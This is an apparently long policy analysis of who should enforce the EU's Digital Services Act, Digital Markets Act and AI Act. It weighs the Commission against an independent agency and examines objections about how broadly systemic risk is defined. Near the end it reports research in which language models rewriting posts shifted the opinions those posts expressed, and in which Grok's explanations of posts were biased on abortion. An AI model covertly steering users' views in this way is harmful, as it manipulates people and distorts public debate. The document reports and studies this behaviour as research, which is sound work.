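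But the EU's size helps only if the Commission hires enough of these people. In 2025 the head of its competition department warned that 19 staff, instead of the planned 80, were supervising compliance with the DMA. In 2022 De Streel and Monti had already called the planned number low, noting that the UK's competition authority had almost 50 data analysts and AI experts.

Google's shopping case also shows the value and limits of the Commission's bargaining weight. In September 2024, the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's €2.4 billion fine, after a fight that a small national authority might have struggled to keep up. But Google has plenty of bargaining weight too. It was able to contest the fine for more than seven years after the Commission's decision, and Zenner and Koomen cite a report that it needed only fourteen days of business to cover the fine.

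The strongest objection to a distant enforcer is that it may lack local knowledge. An official in Brussels may well miss a coded insult in a Hungarian election campaign. Hungary told the Council in 2021 that judging content moderation often requires a deep understanding of national law and of a country's social and cultural context. Poland argued that coordinators in users' own countries could supply such "invaluable knowledge", although it later failed to set up its own coordinator properly.

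De Streel and Monti propose centralising the decision but involving national authorities in the work. The European Central Bank does this when it supervises the eurozone's biggest banks through joint teams with national supervisors. The DSA lets the Commission ask coordinators for help but does not create permanent joint teams.

A well-funded EU agency could offer the same expertise and weight, so the case for the Commission in particular depends more on its other jobs.

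### Several laws, the same companies

The Commission enforces competition law, the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act's rules on models, often against the same companies. For example, the DSA requires Meta to keep a public archive of its advertisements, and in 2025 the Commission fined Meta under the DMA for not offering users a version of its service that used less of their data. Officials who have learned how Meta's advertising system works during one case should need less time on the next.

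Before either law was final, De Streel and Monti argued that the DSA's transparency duties for advertising and recommendation systems could support enforcement of the DMA. They proposed a joint task force of the Commission's competition and digital departments. The benefit of such cooperation may be even greater for ChatGPT, because the DSA team and the AI Office are both in the digital department.

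For this to work, the teams have to cooperate, and the law has to let them share what they find. Zenner and Koomen write that the AI Office and the DSA and DMA teams have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes, even though Commission insiders often praise the "synergies" of having everything under one roof. They do not describe a particular case, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

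The legal obstacle is clearer. De Streel and Monti write that evidence can move from one investigation to another only if the law provides for the transfer and the evidence does not come from a procedure that gave the company weaker protection. Without the second condition, officials could collect documents under the easier procedure and use them where the company should have had stronger rights. The consent rule in the 2026 omnibus is a further obstacle, since a company that expects the evidence to hurt it has little reason to agree.

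The Commission also has no enforcement role in most of the EU's digital laws. In September 2026 Zenner and Koomen counted 171 such laws and found that the Commission had enforcement tasks under only 12, with ten exclusive mandates and eight shared with member states. TikTok's recommendation system, for example, has to comply with the DSA, the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's audiovisual rules, and national authorities enforce the last two. The count somewhat understates the Commission's role, because the 12 laws include the most important ones written for the largest platforms and AI models.

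### Enforcers who also draft the law

The Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation, so if its investigators find that companies are getting around a rule, their colleagues can propose a better one. Sometimes the Commission can make the change itself. For example, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it adjust the computing threshold for models with systemic risk as technology develops, and the AI Office's tests could show whether 10^25 operations is still the right threshold.

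The protection of minors shows how this can work under the DSA. Two months after opening the pornography cases, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, including advice on checking users' ages. It also tested an age-verification app with five countries and later added the option of using a passport or identity card. A platform would now find it harder to argue that there is no workable way to check ages. CFG also thinks the DSA cases revealed gaps in the law, particularly on manipulative design, which the Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address.

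This argument depends on the Commission using what it learns to close gaps. But the Commission could also remove duties that have proved difficult to enforce or unpopular with industry, and it could use new laws to expand its own role. The omnibus, for example, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office exclusive powers over more of them. Zenner and Koomen observe that the Commission welcomes centralisation when it gains power but resists handing power to independent bodies.

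The Commission could also learn from investigations without conducting them itself. De Streel and Monti suggest that a separate agency could handle enforcement while the Commission concentrates on policy. The agency could report loopholes to the Commission, although some detail would probably be lost. In 2022 they thought the Commission might be the best enforcer in the short run, but saw a "sharp tension" between its role in proposing laws and the independence a regulator needs.

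Wagner raises a point in the Commission's favour when he asks what democratic legitimacy an independent regulator would have for creating new norms. An enforcer that applies a term as open as the DSA's "systemic risk" will partly have to decide what it means. The European Parliament can question commissioners and dismiss the whole Commission. Wagner goes too far when he writes that an independent regulator cannot be politically questioned, because the president of the European Central Bank regularly answers questions in Parliament. But no parliament can remove her over a decision it dislikes. Defenders of the Commission see its greater exposure to politics as a strength when it decides what the rules should mean, though that exposure is harder to defend when the Commission decides whether a particular company has broken them.

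## The case for an independent enforcement agency

EU law requires national telecoms regulators to be independent of the companies they supervise and of political influence. De Streel and Meyers point out in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) that the Commission has no equivalent protection when it acts as a regulator. They quote Didier Reynders, then justice commissioner, who said in 2022 that the Commission could not enforce data protection law the way it enforces the DSA. His reason was that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights reserves that job for an independent authority, and in saying so he came close to conceding that the Commission isn't one.

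Supporters of an independent agency worry mainly that the Commission's other jobs could influence its enforcement. Its trade officials may be asking Washington to lower a steel tariff in the same month that its digital officials are deciding whether to fine an American platform. The same commissioners are responsible for both, so the US can offer them a better deal on steel in return for leniency. Fining the platform could then mean losing that deal, even if the company broke the law. Governments inside the EU have bargaining power too. Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission has a reason to spare a country's leading companies when it needs that country's vote on a new law or the EU budget.

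The pressure can also lead to too much enforcement. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a brief by the economist Mario Mariniello for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warns that the Commission might punish foreign companies in the mistaken belief that this makes Europe less dependent on their technology. He found that the phrase "protect European" appeared in Commission documents on digital policy about four times a year from 2000 to 2019 and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. This is weak evidence, because the Commission probably also published much more about digital policy in the later period.

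Bruegel acknowledges that, as of March 2026, there was no evidence that the Commission had wrongly enforced the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act. The Commission had issued only three infringement decisions under the DSA and the DMA, and no court had reviewed any of them. Proving that the Commission should have opened a case when it didn't is also hard, because outsiders rarely have the information it had. The argument for an agency was therefore based on a growing risk of distorted enforcement rather than proof that distortion had already happened.

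### Why Bruegel would start with the DSA

Mariniello asks, for each law, whether an independent agency would improve enforcement and whether creating one is legally and practically feasible. He thinks the answer to both questions is currently yes only for the DSA.

The DMA overlaps heavily with competition law, which the Commission would keep enforcing because removing that power would require a treaty change. If an agency took over the DMA, investigators would lose the benefit of working on both laws together, and a company might be punished twice for the same conduct.

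The legal obstacles are smaller for the AI Act because much of it works like product regulation, in which the enforcer checks documents and compliance with standards and has fairly little discretion. Mariniello objects that the law keeps changing, as the late addition of the rules on models and the omnibus show. AI Office staff help write the Commission's proposals, and he thinks those proposals could get significantly worse if that expertise moved to an agency. He leaves open creating an agency once the rules have settled.

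The DSA faces the most political pressure of the three because it affects speech. In July 2025 a US House committee published a report calling it a foreign censorship threat, and in January 2026 Poland's president vetoed his country's implementing law, warning of "administrative censorship". Mariniello also expects the DSA's duties to stay much the same, so the Commission would lose less by giving up the staff who know them best.

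That second point looks weaker now than it did in March. The European Commission opened an evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish it by November 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). An evaluation need not lead to new duties, but it makes the DSA less settled than Mariniello assumed.

Since the omnibus, the AI Office starts from a platform's DSA risk assessment when it supervises AI systems on that platform. If only DSA enforcement moved to an agency, the agency would judge X's assessment of Grok while the AI Office, still inside the Commission, relied on the same document, and the two could disagree about whether it was adequate.

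### The anti-money-laundering model

Bruegel would model the agency on the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU created in June 2024. AMLA will directly supervise 40 large cross-border financial groups and can fine them itself. Its chair and five other full-time board members make those decisions. The Commission draws up a list of candidates for chair, Parliament scrutinises it and the Council makes the appointment. Only the Council can remove the chair, and only for serious misconduct or if she no longer meets the conditions of the job. Fees from the supervised companies give AMLA income that politicians cannot easily cut.

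A DSA agency on this model would investigate very large platforms, decide whether they had broken the law, fine them and check that they complied afterwards. The Commission could still designate platforms and would make the final decision on broad principles, such as what counts as an adequate response to systemic risk under the DSA. The agency would turn those principles into technical measures and audit standards. The heads of the national DSA authorities would sit on a general board, and their staff could join the agency's supervisory teams. Companies could ultimately appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

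Mariniello estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 staff. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority expects to employ slightly more than 400 people for its 40 financial groups, or about ten for each. The same ratio for the 21 very large platforms he counts gives 210 staff. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The comparison is rough because supervising a bank's checks on its customers is a very different job from testing a recommendation system. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which would add about 30 staff at the same ratio.

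Many of the staff could come from the Commission's DSA team and from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, its in-house group of technical experts. The EU set up its chemicals agency similarly, by moving experts from the Commission's research centre to Finland. Lawmakers would first have to amend the DSA, and Mariniello expects setting up the agency to take three to four years. He also mentions a faster route, building the agency out of the European Board for Digital Services. But the Commission chairs that Board, so lawmakers would have to redesign it almost completely.

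### How removing a choice can defeat a threat

Counterintuitively, the EU could strengthen its position by giving up an option. Bruegel explains this with a simple game in which the EU chooses whether to enforce its digital rules against an American company, and the US chooses whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement gives the EU a benefit B and the US a loss L. A trade war harms the EU by D(EU) and the US by D(US). Bruegel assumes that B is greater than L, and that a trade war would harm the EU more than enforcement would benefit it (D(EU) > B).

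Bruegel gives no numbers. Suppose that B is 5, L is 3, D(EU) is 8 and D(US) is 4:

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −3, US −7 | EU 5, US −3 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −8, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

The top left cell combines the EU's gain of 5 with its trade-war loss of 8, and the US losses of 3 and 4.

Without any threats, the EU does better by enforcing whatever the US does (−3 is better than −8, and 5 is better than 0). The US does better without a tariff whatever the EU does (−3 is better than −7, and 0 is better than −4). So the EU enforces, and the US objects but doesn't impose a tariff.

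Now suppose the US commits in advance to imposing a tariff if the EU enforces, and the EU believes it. The EU can no longer get 5. It can enforce and get −3, or yield and get 0, so it yields, and the US avoids the losses of a trade war.

With an independent agency, the bottom row of the table no longer applies, because the Commission can't trade away a case it doesn't control. The US then has to choose between −7 with a tariff and −3 without one. It should choose −3, which leaves the EU with 5. In Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), Mariniello compares this to an army burning the bridge behind it to show its enemy that it cannot retreat.

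The result fails if the US retaliates anyway. The EU then gets −3 instead of the 0 it would have got by yielding, and nobody in Brussels can call off the case. With these numbers, an agency is better for the EU than yielding only if the chance of retaliation is below 62.5% (5/8). In general, the chance has to be below B divided by D(EU), so the more a trade war would hurt the EU, the less likely retaliation has to be.

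The model does little to help estimate that chance. In the second version of the game, the US can commit itself to a tariff that hurts its own economy, while in the third it gives up the tariff because of that harm. Bruegel argues that the US could not keep up such retaliation for long, which is plausible, but a game with one round cannot show it. The US might also accept the harm to discourage other countries from fining its companies. Bruegel concedes that threats would continue, and cites one that the US State Department made in January 2026 after Britain's independent regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X. Mariniello regards that threat as empty because the British government can't stop the investigation.

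The commitment would also be incomplete, because the Commission would still propose EU laws and the US could press it to weaken the DSA instead of dropping a case. An agency would therefore protect individual decisions much better than it would protect the rules behind them. Protecting decisions would still be useful, because changing a law requires a public vote in Parliament and the Council, while the Commission can let a case stall without announcing it.

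### Whether independent regulators decide better

Bruegel cites several studies suggesting that political influence affects enforcement. Lambert (2019) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against American banks that lobbied them. Fidrmuc and colleagues (2018) found that authorities were less likely to challenge or block a merger if the buyer had lobbied more beforehand. Mehta and colleagues (2020) found that mergers received more favourable reviews in the districts of powerful members of Congress who sat on committees overseeing competition policy.

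These findings are stronger evidence for the worry than for an independent agency as the remedy. Several of the American bodies that supervise banks and review mergers, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission, are already formally independent, and companies would lobby an independent EU agency too.

Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence ranked higher for the perceived quality of their work. However, experts may think well of an authority partly because it is independent. Countries that protect their regulators may also have better courts and civil services, which would improve enforcement anyway. The study also found that larger authorities did better, which is as much a reason to hire more people at the Commission as to create an agency.

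Ma (2010) found that agency independence improved competition and merger enforcement only where governments kept no control in practice, and Guidi (2015) confirmed this. Koop and Jordana (2022) surveyed studies of utility and financial regulators. These studies tended to find either a significant benefit from independence or no significant effect.

Bruegel concludes that delegation would "greatly improve" digital enforcement, although it calls the empirical evidence limited and the comparisons between countries imperfect. The studies support the more modest claim that independence often helps and seldom seems to do harm, provided politicians actually leave the regulator alone. None of them tested an agency enforcing anything like the DSA's systemic risk rules, which require the regulator to judge effects on elections or free expression.

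### What the EU treaties allow

Even a well-designed agency could fail in court, because the Meroni doctrine limits what EU institutions can delegate. They can give an outside body clearly defined executive tasks, under supervision, but not broad discretion that amounts to making policy. The doctrine is named after a case that Meroni, an Italian metal company, won in 1958 against the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the Commission's forerunner.

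The Court of Justice relaxed this limit in 2014. Britain had challenged the power of the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall. The Court upheld the power. As Bruegel reads the judgment, an agency can exercise some discretion, especially in work that needs technical expertise, if objective criteria and specific conditions limit that discretion and judges can review the result.

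Under that test, an agency could probably request documents, inspect premises and run tests. Fines are harder to justify. Bruegel thinks an agency could impose them if clear criteria limited its choice of amount, but the Commission set X's €120 million fine without any published formula or guidelines, so someone would have to write such criteria first.

The greatest difficulty is deciding whether a platform has done enough about systemic risk under the DSA. If a video service reduces election misinformation but removes many lawful posts in the process, the regulator has to weigh one harm against the other. Mariniello accepts that such assessments may be partly subjective. These decisions most need an independent judge because they are the most exposed to political pressure, but the discretion they involve also makes them the hardest to delegate lawfully. He proposes that Commission guidelines,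 codes of conduct and audit rules narrow the agency's discretion. This would help in court, but the more detailed the guidelines, the more influence the Commission would keep over the outcome.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the Meroni doctrine remains. Mariniello thinks later practice has superseded it, but a commentary that Zenner and Koomen cite calls a June 2024 judgment on failing banks a "revival" of Meroni. Bruegel, like Zenner and Koomen, treats AMLA as confirmation that the EU can delegate serious powers. But its creation is evidence that lawmakers think such delegation is legal, which is weaker than a judgment upholding it. The legal scholar Marta Simoncini, whom Zenner and Koomen also cite, objects that judges have gradually approved a constitutional change that voters and governments never properly chose.

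### Turning a funding agency into an enforcer

Zenner runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, and Koomen is an analyst of democracy and technology. In September 2026 they proposed a broader agency than Bruegel's, and a different way of creating it. The EU would first set up a forum in 2027 where its digital regulators could share evidence and methods. Then, during the 2028–2034 budget period, it would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) into a Digital Enforcement Agency. Any treaty change would come after that.

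HaDEA manages EU funding programmes and has no power to investigate companies. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) considers it suitable for conversion into an enforcer because nobody has much interest in defending its present form. It already has offices in Brussels, a personnel department and an accounting system. The EU has also changed its responsibilities before. The agency worked on health and food safety from 2005, gained consumer and agricultural programmes in 2014, and took on digital, industry and space programmes in 2021.

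According to the summary of their longer paper, the reform would need no "standalone legislative proposal". This is too optimistic, because the paper later explains that an executive agency cannot enforce law against private companies, so the EU would need a founding act to convert HaDEA into a different kind of body. Lawmakers would also have to amend the DSA, the AI Act and other laws to transfer the powers. Reusing HaDEA would save some administrative work and might help the plan win support, but it wouldn't avoid the main legislative dispute.

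The new agency would enforce the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act, and would intervene in cross-border data protection cases where national enforcement had failed. The Commission would still designate platforms and models. Zenner and Koomen respond to Mariniello's concern about changing AI rules by arguing that the relevant parts of the AI Act will have been in force for two years by 2028. That would give officials some experience with the rules, but lawmakers could still change them.

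Zenner and Koomen's estimate of 450 to 500 staff is about twice Bruegel's, although both start from AMLA's ratio of ten staff per company. Zenner and Koomen apply the ratio separately to four areas of work, which gives 70 people for digital markets, 180 for online safety, 140 for AI models and data, and 80 for democratic integrity. Many companies appear in more than one area, and at least five appear in all four. If each company were counted only once, the 20 to 24 companies would need 200 to 240 staff. Counting a company once for each area makes sense if, for example, Google's search engine and its AI models need different specialists, as they probably do. About 350 of the staff would come from the Commission's enforcement teams, but this figure is based on planned posts, some of which the Commission may never have filled.

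Some of the proposal's most useful ideas are procedural. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case, whereas the new agency would have a fixed period for each stage. If it missed a deadline, it would have to notify an oversight board, and an appeal board could then set a binding date for completion. Current politicians and senior Commission officials could not become chair. The chair would serve five years and could be reappointed once. Allowing reappointment seems a mistake in a plan meant to ensure independence, because a chair who wants a second term has a reason to please the institutions that decide on it. A single longer term would avoid this.

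Zenner and Koomen expect resistance to an independent agency from the Commission, well-funded national regulators, some technology companies and governments that want a small EU budget. Bertuzzi reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that similar earlier plans met strong opposition from Brussels and national capitals. Governments have shown some interest, since a single EU digital regulator was on the agenda when ministers from 13 countries met in autumn 2025.

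### Separating functions inside the Commission

A milder reform would keep the powers within the Commission but divide its staff. De Streel and Meyers suggest independent teams for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial policy. This would be quicker than creating an agency, and the Meroni doctrine would not apply because the Commission would not be delegating powers to an outside body.

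Separate teams could stop a trade official from pressuring an investigator, but the commissioners would still make the final decision. According to Zenner and Koomen, the president of the Commission delayed a fine against Google in early 2026 after the competition department had prepared it. Separate teams would not have prevented that delay, because it came from the president.

De Streel and Meyers also describe a much more radical option, splitting the Commission into a political executive, a regulatory authority and a body that makes member states follow single-market rules. They also suggest a European Digital Agency modelled on eurozone bank supervision. CERRE, which published their paper, received support or input for the project from Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, among others. These companies might welcome a more predictable regulator, though it is less clear that they would want it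 to be tougher.

### Accountability, expertise and time

Under the AMLA model, Parliament would lose the leverage over the enforcer that it now has through its power to dismiss the Commission. Courts could still overturn unlawful decisions, but they mainly review whether a regulator acted lawfully, and an agency could set poor priorities or be far too cautious without breaking the law. Zenner and Koomen add parliamentary hearings and an oversight board, but accept that their design does not fully resolve the accountability problem.

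The loss of expertise would affect future laws more than current cases. Most of the investigators would move to the agency, so it would start with people who knew the platforms. The Commission would then draft the next law without them, and Bruegel warns that its proposals could get worse.

The delay may be the biggest practical objection to an agency. Bruegel's three to four years cover only the time needed to set it up after lawmakers have agreed on it. The Commission proposed AMLA in July 2021, and it should be fully operational in about mid-2028, roughly seven years later. At that pace, an agency proposed in 2027 would be ready around 2034, five years after the current US president's term ends. It might still be worth having then, since other governments will make threats too, but it can't protect the cases that are open now. Some of those cases could slow down while staff change employer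 and lawyers argue about which body is responsible for them.

### The review that the AI Act requires

In October 2020 Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether an existing or new authority could enforce the DSA. According to Bruegel, the Commission did not do this, but lawmakers required a similar assessment in Article 112 of the AI Act. The Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029 it must assess the structure of enforcement and "the possible need for a Union agency". Bruegel thinks an agency for the AI Act is premature, but the topics the Commission has announced for its DSA evaluation do not include who should enforce the DSA.

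The Commission will also be reviewing its own position. De Streel and Meyers argue that it has played down faults in its own work before. They think its 2020 and 2024 evaluations of the GDPR, for example, paid too little attention to the law's effects on innovation. They want the European Court of Auditors, which is independent of the Commission, to have a larger role in such evaluations.

Zenner and Koomen want an agency in the EU budget that begins in 2028, because they think new EU bodies are much harder to establish between budget negotiations. But the Commission may not say whether the AI Act needs an agency until more than a year after that budget starts.

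## Objections to how broadly systemic risk is defined

An independent agency would have to apply the same open-ended rules the Commission applies now. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act sets a level at which systemic risk becomes unacceptable. Some critics fear that the Commission will decide this on political grounds, especially for lawful speech. Others fear that companies will decide it by choosing risks, safeguards and benchmarks that suit them.

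### How lawful posts can disappear without an order

Under recital 84 of the DSA, platforms should also look at information that is legal but contributes to a systemic risk, and pay particular attention to misleading content, including disinformation. *Who Decides What Counts as Disinformation in the EU?*, a 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, points out that EU law does not directly punish disinformation. A false rumour about a candidate can therefore be lawful to post and still add to a risk the platform must reduce.

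When the Commission opened its case against X, Bovermann (2024) explained in *Putting X's Community Notes to the Test* that a platform breaches its duty to mitigate risk if it does too little about disinformation. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025) describes this as a duty to act before there is a sufficiently foreseeable danger, in line with the EU's precautionary principle.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion cannot tell whether its handling of misleading posts about migration would satisfy the Commission. Stricter moderation would cost it €2 million a year in lost advertising, while the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. Stricter moderation would therefore save money on average if it lowered the yearly chance of that fine by more than one in 600. The company has little reason to consider the lawful posts its filters remove by mistake, because the users who wrote them bear most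 of the loss.

This example overstates the pressure, because the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine straight away. Article 35 also obliges platforms to consider free expression, so a company that deleted every post about migration would probably breach the DSA too. But a company may well expect more trouble from a public scandal than from deleting thousands of posts without anyone noticing.

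The users who wrote those posts would have no Commission decision to challenge. They could complain to the platform or go to an out-of-court settlement body, but the platform would cite its own terms of service.

### The House committee's evidence

The most detailed version of the censorship objection is in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, who subpoenaed internal documents from technology companies. The report argues that vaguely defined risks and heavy fines lead platforms to remove anything that European regulators might dislike. Large platforms mostly apply one set of content rules worldwide, so when a company tightens a rule to satisfy those regulators, the change also applies to posts from the United States.

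One objection is that a broad definition of systemic risk will lead companies to restrict too much speech, even when the Commission has not asked them to. The best evidence for this is in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), which quotes an internal TikTok document from March 2024. The document describes changes to the company's worldwide rules as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment", misinformation that undermines public trust, and media presented out of context. Lawful political posts could easily fall under those descriptions. The document does not show that the Commission asked for these particular rules, but the objection does not depend on such a request.

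The documents also cast doubt on whether platforms can freely decline to follow the EU's voluntary measures. Google staff wrote in 2023 that they did not "really have a choice" about taking part in work under the EU's disinformation code. According to Meta's notes of a March 2024 meeting, the head of the Commission's DSA enforcement unit told platforms that they could depart from its election guidelines only if their own measures were "equal or better".

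Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned that "spillovers" into the EU could lead to measures against the platform. The Commission treated the letter as his own initiative, and he resigned the following month. The letter still shows how easily an official can describe a political interview as a risk that a platform has to manage.

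Other parts of the reports are weaker:

- Before Slovakia's 2023 election, TikTok's moderation guide classed "There are only two genders" as hate speech, while noting that some such opinions were common in Slovak politics. The House Judiciary Committee shows that the Commission was pressing TikTok at the time, but not that this pressure produced the rule.
- At a closed workshop in May 2025, the Commission used a case in which comments such as "we need to take back our country" counted as illegal hate speech. This was a hypothetical exercise, not a decision, and the meaning of such a comment depends on what it replies to.
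- Requests to remove posts about electric cars and immigration came from bodies in Poland, France and Germany. They show what national officials may try to suppress, not how the Commission uses its powers over systemic risk.

The House Judiciary Committee also argues that out-of-court settlement encourages platforms to remove posts, because a platform that loses pays the settlement body's fees. But users can challenge wrongful removals before the same body, and the platform pays the fees if it loses those cases too. Platforms can reduce some risks without removing posts, by labelling them, recommending them less or slowing down mass sharing. The committee objects to some of these measures too, and reducing a post's audience does restrict speech, though less than deleting it.

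The official replies have not dealt with the strongest part of the argument, which concerns recital 84 and legal content. Thunder's *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU* quotes a Commission spokesman who called the 2026 allegations "Pure nonsense". The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the DSA to American laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright, because the DSA requires companies to remove illegal content. That comparison does not cover the legal content that recital 84 concerns.

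### The Polish vetoes

Poland's dispute over the DSA is weaker evidence against the Commission than it first appears, because the disputed bill would have given blocking powers to two Polish state bodies. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed his government's bill in January 2026, comparing an official who decides what people may post to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. He thought citizens should not have to fight officials for the right to express an opinion. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026), the two bodies could have blocked content such as criminal threats, child abuse material and hate speech. Authors would have had 14 days to object, and a court would then have reviewed the case.

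These national powers would have covered illegal content, not systemic risk. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that negotiated many of the bill's safeguards, reports in *President’s veto further delays the implementation of the DSA in Poland* (2026) that Nawrocki called the DSA itself generally good but accused the government of spoiling its implementation with an extra procedure.

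The Polish president's next actions fit that account. In September he signed a law that made the head of the communications regulator Poland's Digital Services Coordinator, with the power to fine platforms, according to Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA*. On 13 November he vetoed another bill on blocking content. Anews' *Polish president vetoes EU online safety law again, deepening standoff with government* (2026) quotes his argument that only independent courts should decide whether a post is criminal.

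His principle is still relevant to the Commission. Under the January bill, an author would have been notified of a case about their post and could have taken the case to court. If a platform tightens its rules to satisfy the Commission, no authority has to notify the author. Someone who thinks officials should not judge speech without a court therefore has more reason to worry about the DSA's systemic risk rules than about the Polish bill, unless the Commission uses only measures that do not depend on what posts say.

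### Where European scholars draw the line

Some European critics share the worry about speech but do not accept that the DSA is a censorship law. Tech Policy Press' *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning* warns that the Commission's lack of independence may let political factors affect its judgements about systemic risk. The warning concerned a report on Russian disinformation that the Commission had ordered. The report was the first of its kind and could set a precedent for later cases.

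*The Digital Services Act's red line* accepts that the rules on risk are very vague, but rejects the idea that the Commission will inevitably become a Ministry of Truth. The Commission may not invent binding content rules, so it cannot tell platforms which lawful statements to ban or suppress. It can still do a lot about disinformation, such as expecting a platform to detect networks of fake accounts, whichever party they support.

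The Commission has also recognised the danger of censorship. According to *Disinformation Dilemma*, an article on political satire, the Commission once called for safeguards against censoring "critical, satirical, dissenting or shocking speech".

The legal limit is clear, but a breach might be hard to prove. If the Commission finds a platform's labels on certain posts inadequate, and later finds that recommending those posts less is also inadequate, the platform has few options left except removal, even though the Commission has never named a forbidden opinion.

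*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (2024) argues that public bodies should not set the substantive standards at all, because freedom of expression binds them directly. It proposes that the Commission instead run a procedure through which civil society groups refine the standards over time. This would do little to reassure the House Republicans, because one such group at the May 2025 workshop wanted platforms to remove "everything that can be considered as hateful and harmful", according to a company's notes.

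### When companies choose the yardstick

According to literature reviewed in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the DSA's open list leaves the meaning of "systemic risk" exposed to both political pressure and negotiation by platforms. A company first has to decide which "system" to assess, such as the whole platform, the recommendation feed or the software that places advertisements. A risk that looks serious in the feed may look small across the whole platform.

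Computer scientists, sociologists and lawyers can each have good reasons for modelling the same risk in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between these models. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call this the "convergence problem".

The choice of benchmark can change the conclusion about how serious a risk is. If a video app has 10 billion views a day and 0.01% of them are of clips that encourage self-harm, the company can truthfully report either that 99.99% of views are free of such material or that there are a million harmful views a day. If those million views are concentrated among 50,000 teenagers, each of them sees 20 such clips a day on average. This last figure is the most informative about harm to minors, but the DSA does not require the company to use it.

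Part of the problem with the AI Act's definition is that it is too narrow. A systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of this condition and conclude, with some regret, that a risk qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. Help with a biological weapon could qualify, but biased screening of job applications might not if an older model is just as biased, even when the bias affects millions of people. A model may also drop out of the most advanced group because competitors have released better ones, though its own risks have not changed.

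The Code of Practice adds to this difficulty because discrimination and large-scale false output are not among the four risks that every signatory must examine. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they are the first to judge whether anything they find is systemic.

The review also covers the charge of "risk theatre", that the AI Act's duties create an appearance of control while it remains uncertain which risks they cover. A developer could hire evaluators and write long reports on the four named risks without examining the harm its users are most likely to face. The charge goes too far when applied to the whole Code, because a company that promises in advance not to release a model above a certain limit accepts a real constraint. It is much more convincing for risks outside the four.

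### Why finance can measure what platforms cannot

EU financial law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy. That wording is hardly more precise than the AI Act's, but financial regulators have the advantage of indicators and a common unit, money.

Suppose Bank A fails and cannot repay the €5 billion it owes Bank B. Bank B has only €4 billion of capital to absorb losses, so it fails too. Bank B owes €3 billion to Bank C, which has €6 billion of capital and survives. A regulator with the banks' accounts can see that the failures would stop at Bank C, and can require Bank B to hold more capital before Bank A fails.

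Platforms have no equivalent of a bank's capital, and regulators have no common unit for measuring harms as different as teenagers' lost sleep and a false rumour before an election. Palumbo, another scholar in the review, sees this as a constitutional problem. Financial regulators have fairly explicit mandates and indicators, while the two digital laws delegate more political discretion on a weaker democratic basis.

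Research on finance also raises a doubt about the AI Act's focus on individual models. Economists usually define systemic risk as the risk that a whole system will break down, often through a chain of failures. Hacker and colleagues apply this idea to banks that use models trained on similar data. The models could all make the same mistake during a market panic, and a separate report on each model might miss that danger.

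The comparison flatters finance somewhat. Economists had formal accounts of systemic risk by the 1990s, and the 2008 crisis happened anyway.

Some effects on public debate may also be easier to measure than critics assume. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models by asking them to draft or improve posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The paper then modelled how such shifts spread through a social network where each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting view and what they read.

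A simple case of the model shows why the network matters. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and everyone starts at 0.5. People give 20% of the weight to their starting view and 80% to other people's posts. The AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1, so a post at 0.5 reads as 0.55. Opinions settle at an average of about 0.64. That is a shift of about 0.14, nearly three times the 0.05 shift the AI made in the first post. A company that tested the tool one post at a time would miss most of the effect.

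This result comes from a model, not from measuring what voters think. But Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a feature that X already offers, in which Grok explains posts. The context Grok supplied agreed with posts against abortion rights more often than with posts in favour of them, and they traced the difference to one instruction from X. Regulators could test for this kind of bias without deciding which side is right about abortion.

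### What guidelines can and cannot fix

Defenders of the two laws reply that guidelines, codes and audit rules make the gap smaller than it looks. Under EU case law, an institution cannot depart from its own guidelines without giving good reasons, so guidelines restrict the Commission as well as the companies.

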